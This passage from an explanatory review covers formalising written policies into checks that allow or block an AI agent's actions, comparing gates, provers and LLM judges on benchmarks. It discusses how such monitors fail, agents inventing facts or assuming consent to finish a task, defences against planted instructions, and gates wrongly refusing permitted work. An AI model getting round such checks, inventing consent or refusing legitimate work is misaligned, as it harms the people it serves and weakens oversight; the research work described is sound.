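|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | none |
| Tax claims | 47% | 42% | 12% | none |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Immigration | 77.3% | none | none | 22.7% |
| Housing | 93.5% | none | none | 6.5% |

A "wrong rule" error means applying the wrong section or fee schedule. A "wrong facts" error means applying the right rule to incorrectly recorded facts, such as the wrong filing status. Both are reading errors, which a solver can't correct. If Mrs Hale asked the night nurse but the program records that she asked the agent, the solver will correctly derive from that record a permission that the agent doesn't have.

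If a program won't run, it gives no verdict, and the agent can ask a person instead. Programs left more tasks unanswered than direct prompting did but gave fewer wrong answers. The benchmark scores unanswered tasks and wrong answers alike as failures, but in a care home an unanswered question is far better than an unauthorised opening. However, many of the faulty programs did run and printed a wrong answer.

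The benchmark also loses much of the benefit of using programs by having the model translate the statute afresh for every case, so two runs can produce two versions of the law. A home could instead translate its handbook once, have the manager check the result, and use the model only to supply the facts. *Imprompt* (2026), which describes a language for combining prompts with ordinary code, tested a similar approach on tax questions, encoding the statutory provisions in advance. Running that encoding step by step was more accurate than asking the models directly, and gave the best accuracy for all three models. The reported accuracy is 51.4%, which is unimpressive for yes-or-no questions, although runs that failed to finish counted as wrong.

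### Looking up the rules

Long statutes pose a separate problem, because most provisions don't bear on a given case. In June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, tried putting the statute in a file for the model to search. The model ran in a harness, software that lets it issue commands, read the results and continue. These are the scores for tax owed with the most elaborate harness in the main comparison:

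| Model | Statute in the prompt | Statute in a file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | 8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

The results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that searching helps frontier models and hurts open ones. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, has the best score, and Kimi K2 improved from the lowest starting point. The baggage fee results fit the conclusion better, since every open model fell to 5% or less with this harness while GPT-5.2 rose from 2.5% to 36%. On tax claims, however, five of the six open models improved.

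The researchers suggest that weaker models spend the extra steps becoming more confident in wrong answers. Based on their error counts, timeouts may explain some of the losses instead. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, and open models ran out of time in a quarter of their attempts with this harness, compared with under 2% for the others. A slow server could cause these timeouts. The gains are also hard to attribute to looking things up, because the harness let models run Python for the arithmetic.

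The starting scores are another reason for caution. With the statute in the prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 16% on tax owed and 28% on baggage fees in the original benchmark, but 54% and 86% in the follow-up. The cause of these differences is unclear, and they are larger than most of the effects either study reports.

### Results from the newest models

There seem to be no published scores on this benchmark for the strongest models of autumn 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Law And Order* (October 2026), a paper on turning tax forms and their instructions into programs. Without formalisation, GPT-6 scored 38.0%, 54.0%, 83.2% and 88.0% on four measures, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came within four points of it on each. The lower figures suggest that better models alone haven't solved the problem.

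The paper's own method is to write a program, run it on test cases, and use the failures to find and repair the faulty part. The test cases come from OpenTaxSolver, existing tax software whose program for the main 2025 federal form has 2,625 lines. Tax is unusual in having existing software to check against. For a handbook, the manager would have to write the test cases and decide the right answers herself.

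### Choosing the logic for a prover

Prolog has no built-in notion of obligation, so the model has to define one or work without one. A theorem prover, which searches for a proof that a conclusion follows from given premises, can use a logic that already includes obligation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* uses a method called LogiKEy to define several logics inside the more expressive language of one prover, Isabelle/HOL, so that a designer can switch logics without changing the prover.

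The process has four steps:

1. A language model translates the premises, an explanation and the conclusion into the chosen logic.
2. The software checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict one another.
3. The prover tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The researchers ran GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model on 103 examples, 47 of them typical of medical ethics. They compared first-order logic, which has no deontic operators, with standard deontic logic (KD) and two logics of conditional obligation. GPT-4o with standard deontic logic found a proof most often, in 80 of the 103 cases. It needed fewer revisions with this logic than with the others. First-order logic succeeded less often overall, but it produced fewer malformed formulas and did best on commonsense problems.

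One reason for the difference is that standard deontic logic includes the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", which GPT-4o handled inconsistently in the test by Ozeki and colleagues. In first-order logic, someone has to add that step as a premise. The drawback of standard deontic logic is that it also includes Ross's inference.

Success in this experiment means the prover accepted the final explanation, which may contain a premise the model added to make the proof work. The researchers didn't assess whether people would find the revisions natural. The 78% success rate therefore measures how often the system can complete an argument, but a care home would want to know how often the completed argument is bad.

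### Norms that stay in prose

The developers of the leading language models mostly leave norms in prose. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude explains the company's aims and reasons at length and relies on the model's judgment to apply them. It says that firm rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but that they can't anticipate every situation. It therefore sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, and leaves Claude to weigh the relevant considerations in most other decisions.

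OpenAI's Model Spec is structured more like a legal code. It ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fundamental rules first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. Some provisions are defaults that a developer or user may change. Many provisions include sample conversations that contrast a good reply with a bad one, which help clarify vague terms much as decided cases do for a court.

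The Model Spec's levels resemble the ranking of rules in defeasible deontic logic, but in the logic a program finds the opposing rules and applies the ranking. With the Model Spec, the language model first has to recognise that two instructions conflict, and models that interpret the same principle differently may also differ on whether there is a conflict. Prose works better when Mrs Hale asks what "they" want now, because a document that explains the reason for a privacy rule helps a model interpret her question. Prose is a weaker basis for the ban itself, which the manager will want the agent to apply in the same way every morning.

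## Checking an agent's actions against extracted rules

The assistant agent has a formal version of the rule about mail and is about to put Mrs Hale's letter into its letter opener. To compare this action with the rule, a checker needs grounding, which connects the rule's atoms to the envelope, to what Mrs Hale has said and to the commands that move the machine. Without grounding, the checker can't use the rule to block the action, even if the formula is correct.

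### Grounding the rule about mail

| Atom | What could establish it |
|---|---|
| staff(agent) | a setting that the manager fixes once |
| mail(letter) | the address on the envelope, compared with the list of residents |
| asked(agent, letter) | the resident's own words to the agent |
| open(agent, letter) | any command that would open the envelope |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If the designer ties "open" only to a command called open_envelope, an agent that also has a general cutting command could slit the envelope with scissors without triggering the rule. The designer has to check every command and mark each one that could open an envelope.

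"Asked" needs the most thought. The agent's own belief that Mrs Hale asked is poor evidence, because a language model may conclude that she did simply because that lets it finish its task. A carer's report is better, but it doesn't establish that she asked this agent. Her own words are the best evidence, if the agent can tell that she is the one speaking. Agents rarely have to check this in customer service, where most of the systems below were tested, because anything typed to the agent is assumed to come from the one customer in the conversation, but in a care home a visitor can talk to the agent too.

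"Oh, what do they want now?" isn't clear enough to make asked(agent, letter) true. The agent can reply "Shall I open it for you?" and treat a "yes" as the request. The designer has to decide how long the "yes" lasts. It seems safest to let it cover opening one letter once, and to record a standing request separately, with a date, so that Mrs Hale can withdraw it.

### Windows and air conditioning

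*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) shows how a checker for an in-car voice assistant can handle duties as well as bans. The paper starts from a car maker's written policy. One rule requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%".

A language model translates the policy once, in two passes. The first identifies the type of rule (an automatic action) and the command that triggers it. The second adds a query, a threshold and an obligation:

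```
trigger:     set_air_conditioning(on)
query:       get_vehicle_window_positions
threshold:   window_*_position > 20
obligation:  open_close_window(that window, 0)
```

The asterisk stands for any window. From here on, ordinary code does the work:

1. The assistant drafts a command to turn on the air conditioning. The draft triggers the rule, but nothing happens in the car yet.
2. If the assistant hasn't looked up the window positions, the checker demands that query first.
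3. Say the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%. The checker estimates what the positions would be after the draft had run. Here they stay the same.
4. It finds two windows above 20% and fills in the obligation for each.
5. It subtracts whatever the assistant has already done or included in the draft. Two closing commands remain, and the checker sends them back with the evidence, such as "25 > 20".
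6. The assistant adds the commands. In the new estimate both windows are at 0, so nothing is missing and the draft goes through.

The estimate in step 3 detects violations that the draft would cause. If the assistant had proposed turning on the air conditioning and opening every window halfway, the checker would have required it to close them all.

The translation also keeps only one reading of an ambiguous rule, with no warning. It closes only the windows that are more than 20% open, so the rear window, at 10%, stays as it is. The English could equally mean that all the windows should close once any of them is more than 20% open. This is the same kind of choice as the one about "them" in the rule about mail, and the checker will enforce whichever reading the model picked.

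Beyond this core, 25 checks test for other faults. One blocks any identifier that no earlier query returned. Another requires the assistant to ask the driver and receive a yes before opening a window beyond 25% while the air conditioning is on.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three tries at each, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant:

| | With the checker | Organisers' baseline |
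|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three tries | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Solved in at least one try | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Average success per try | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tokens per try | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Time per turn | 19.2 s | 3.2 s |

The results differ by one task on the competition's main measure, shown in the first row. The checker did best on tasks that test whether the assistant makes things up, which code can check against earlier results. It did worst on ambiguous requests. Code can confirm that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but, as Bouchekir and colleagues point out, it can't determine whether the assistant should have asked. They didn't test the window-style obligations separately, so it's unclear how much these contributed. Nineteen seconds is also a long time for a user to wait for the assistant to operate a window.

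### The four passes of NOMOS

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into a gate, a small program that allows or blocks each command before it runs. The paper is a preprint from the company Corners Co., which is keeping the software private but has published the rules the software produced. The main tests used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy, using tools (commands that read or change a database).

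The compiler has four passes:

1. Parse splits the policy into clauses.
2. Extract is the only pass that uses a language model. For each clause, the model chooses a condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the condition should block. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Resolve compares each candidate rule with the definitions of the tools, and repairs or rejects those that couldn't work. Candidates that only a minority of the five runs produced also drop out.
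4. Materialize writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a log of every repair and rejection.

People have to write the list of conditions beforehand, along with code that evaluates each one. The three customer-service policies needed 34 conditions. Most of the grounding happens in this step, which takes skilled manual work, although one list can be reused for many versions of a policy.

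Before each tool call, the gate finds the rules for that tool and checks their conditions. It takes facts only from the results of earlier calls and from what the customer wrote, never from the agent's own statements. If it blocks a call, the agent gets an error message quoting the rule and can try something else.

A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, but a precondition stops it. The rule about mail should therefore become a precondition, "the resident has asked", on every command that could open an envelope. This gives the same cautious default as the permission rule in defeasible deontic logic.

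### Rules that could never work

The airline policy produced 79 candidate rules, of which 10 remained at the end. Of the 69 removed, 42 were duplicates from the five runs and 27 were rejected. Eleven of the rejected rules applied to every tool without good reason, eight depended on a detail that the relevant tool doesn't take, five had a condition that nothing in the airline's system could satisfy, and three lacked a majority.

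The best example of a faulty rule comes from the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. But the agent authenticates customers by looking them up, either by e-mail address or by name and postcode, and the rule blocked both lookups, so no conversation could have got past authentication. Resolve detected that the two lookup tools were the only way to meet the condition and removed them from the list of blocked tools.

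The rule "authenticate the user before any action" would prohibit authentication itself if taken literally, because authentication is also an action. A person reading the rule makes that exception without noticing. A care home could easily write a rule with the same problem, such as "Ask the resident before doing anything with her mail", which would stop the agent from carrying a letter to her room to ask.

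To test what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues turned them all off for a separate set of candidates. Without the checks, 8 of the 14 rules from the airline policy couldn't function, and neither could 3 of the 5 from the retail policy.

These checks compare only names, so they can miss a rule that contradicts the policy's meaning. For a telecom company, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending a request while a bill was overdue, the only time one should be sent. The rule passed every structural check. The team caught the error by replaying old conversations. In those where an agent without the gate had succeeded, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. A care home could replay a month of logged mail in the same way to catch a rule that had lost its "unless" in translation.

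### What the violation rates count

The agent in the main experiments was a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that violate the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Rate if one "yes" covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
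| Tasks completed, average per try | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

A "violation" here is a call that changes the database and breaks at least one reference rule. The researchers wrote 16 reference rules for the airline and 11 for retail by hand, separately from the compiled rules, so that the gate wouldn't be evaluated against the same rules it enforces. Lookups don't count, and neither do calls that the gate refused, since they never ran. Breaches of policy clauses that the reference rules don't cover are also excluded. The compiler had produced candidate rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve.

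Both policies require the agent to get explicit confirmation before it changes anything, and nearly half of the original violations depend on how one reads this requirement. Under the reference rules, if a customer says "yes" to a plan with two changes, the first change is allowed and the second is a violation. The fourth row shows the violation rates if one "yes" covers both changes. The rates still fall about 14-fold for the airline and 2.6-fold for retail, compared with 26-fold and 4.5-fold on the stricter reading.

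The fall in the number of calls also matters, because an agent that did nothing would have no violations. The retail result is more convincing because the agent broke far fewer rules while doing nearly as much as before. In the airline test, it made only a third as many changes, and the gate refused 226 attempts.

Yu and colleagues answer that the airline agent also completed more tasks with the gate. The gain wasn't statistically significant for a single try, but the gains in solving a task two, three or four times in a row were. However, *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks as ones in which the agent should refuse the customer's request, so an agent that never changed anything might score up to 48%. The agent with the gate scored 47.6%. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the gate allowed just 28 changes in 250 conversations, and the score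 was 46.8%. These totals don't show which tasks the agents solved, so the gate may have helped both with tasks that call for refusal and with the rest. The totals are also what one would expect if the gate had mostly made the agents refuse more often.

### Legitimate work that the gate blocked

Some refusals were mistakes. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on the tool that changes a reservation's flights. The same tool handles cabin upgrades, which the policy allows even for basic economy, so the gate refused those too. The handwritten reference rules contained the same error, so comparing the extracted rules with them couldn't reveal it. An outside language model that read the whole policy found the error, although it also made many mistakes.

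The gate also refused some calls because it is designed to use up a customer's "yes" on the first attempt, whether or not the attempt works. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second call, and the agent apologised and passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this choice because an agent that retries on its own may drift from what the customer approved. But a customer would probably find it odd to be asked again after a formatting error.

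The cost was highest where agents have to act on what they read. For four further sets of tasks, the team wrote its own one-page policies, whose central rule lets an agent send or change things only if the user has named the recipient, file or other target. (The banking policy also accepts payees from past transactions.) The rule is meant to stop agents from following instructions planted in documents. These are the shares of ordinary tasks completed:

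| Tasks | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office e-mail, files and calendar | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 90.5% | 14.3% |

A request to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team fails because the user never gave the article's address. In a care home, "Open whatever came from the hospital" would fail in the same way, because Mrs Hale hasn't named a letter and the agent has to read the envelopes to find out which one she means. A home that used such a rule would need an exception for targets the resident has described, and code to decide whether a letter fits the description.

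### Proofs and generated verifiers

Some systems try to prove that the checking code is correct. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a request in English into a Python policy function and a list of conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code.

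For the rule about mail, the postcondition might be that the function never returns "allow" when "asked" is false. A proof of this would cover every possible input, which no number of test cases can do. It wouldn't show that "asked" is the right condition, and Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person has to check the conditions against what the user meant. It also wouldn't rule out the reading errors that affected the Prolog programs, because a language model still fills in the function's inputs when the agent runs.

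The system made no errors on a test of which hospital staff may see which patient records. On a second test, about which users may do what on websites, it caught at least 99% of the forbidden actions, but between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) generates a separate verifier for each rule and runs the verifiers while a model is still reasoning. If a verifier finds a violation, the model gets feedback and continues from an earlier point. After five failed corrections, it gives no answer. In one version, a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, generates the verifiers, and proves in the language Lean that each verifier matches its part of the specification. A person then has to check only the specification, but a care home's manager would still need someone who knows Lean to do so.

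In their main result, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 32% to 88% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Verifiers made from the policy alone raised it only to 42%. Rules that the researchers added after studying failed attempts raised it to 71%, and checks based on each customer's request accounted for the rest. The researchers found, for example, that the policy allowed a data top-up of "at most 2GB" while the benchmark required exactly 2GB. Most of the improvement therefore came from requirements that even a faithful translation of the policy could not have supplied, because they weren't in the text.

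### A language model as the judge

A designer can also have a second language model read the policy and judge each action, instead of compiling the policy. Kang and colleagues' verifier receives the whole conversation, the policy and a generated checklist whenever the agent attempts a call that would change something. It either approves the call or explains what is missing, such as an offer of insurance that the agent did not make. With the verifier, the share of airline tasks solved in all four tries rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

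The argument for such a judge is that many rules concern what people have said to each other. Kang and colleagues put about two thirds of the airline requirements in this group. When they hid the conversation from the verifier, it blocked every legitimate change in 104 runs because it could not check whether the customer had agreed. They also tested ToolGuard, which generates ordinary code that can check the details of a tool call but not the conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks requiring a change that succeeded in all four tries fell from 50% to 19% under ToolGuard.

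NOMOS avoids this partly by recording the customer's confirmations as facts. Its developers built their own version of the language-model verifier and found no significant difference in task success between it and NOMOS. The verifier needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations and made them 74% longer, while the gate took microseconds per decision. Because NOMOS's developers ran the comparison themselves, someone else needs to repeat it.

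*Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check whatever can be settled from the records, such as dates and amounts, and a small model to give probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the conversation. One of these is "Did the user actually request to cancel this reservation (not just inquire about it)?" The question about Mrs Hale is the same, except that it concerns opening the letter instead of cancelling a reservation.

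In a single trial, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50% of airline tasks without the gate, 68% with only the code checks, 57% with only the questions and 72% with both. Telling the agent to reconsider every change, right or wrong, didn't help GPT-4.1, but it helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the full gate did.

Two of the settings would be wrong for mail. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, so a 30% chance that the resident asked would count as a request. After two refusals, the agent's next attempt goes through unchecked. These settings keep a customer-service agent from getting stuck, but a care home would want a high probability that the resident asked before the agent opens anything, and no limit on refusals.

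An agent can also comply with the policy without doing what the customer wanted. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect calls in a labelled sample violated none of the questions, because the questions came from the policy. Similarly, if an agent checks only whether Mrs Hale asked it to open something, it won't catch the mistake of opening her bank statement when she meant the hospital letter.

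### What these checks miss

A gate on tool calls doesn't cover speech. The rule about opening residents' letters could reasonably be accompanied by "Staff may not tell visitors what is in a resident's letters," which the agent can break just by talking. Yu and colleagues put such rules outside the scope of NOMOS. The in-car system does check one kind of statement. If the assistant says it has closed the windows, there must be a matching command. Deciding whether a remark gives away the contents of a letter is much harder and would probably need a language model.

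Bhat and colleagues list "respond as soon as possible" among the fuzzy rules that are hard to check reliably. A manager could replace the phrase with "within thirty minutes", but a gate that runs only when the agent proposes an action won't catch a missed deadline while the agent is idle. The system also needs a timer.

The same goes for most duties to act. If the agent opens a letter by mistake, it has to tell the resident, and a gate that only blocks actions can't detect that it hasn't. The in-car system can work out missing actions once a triggering command appears, and opening the letter could be such a trigger. *Think Before You Act* has a related check for steps an agent should have tried when it is about to give up on a customer. Neither would catch a duty that begins with an event in the world, such as an urgent letter arriving in the tray, unless a sensor reports it.

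The gate doesn't enforce clauses that the compiler misses, and its log doesn't show that they are missing. Vague policies tend to cause the opposite error, making the checks too strict. One policy in the tests by Bhat and colleagues warned against using tools before obtaining "the necessary information". The verifiers generated from it were cautious and sometimes blocked tasks that the agent could have completed safely.

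Finally, a rule can be an accurate translation of a bad policy. Suppose the handbook said "Staff must open residents' mail and remove any complaints about the home." A compiler could translate this correctly, a prover could verify the code, and an obligation engine like the one in the car would make the agent go back and open any letter it had left sealed. The violation rate would be close to zero. All these systems use the written policy as the standard, so they would protect a resident's right to private mail only if someone entered it as a separate rule and ranked it above the handbook.
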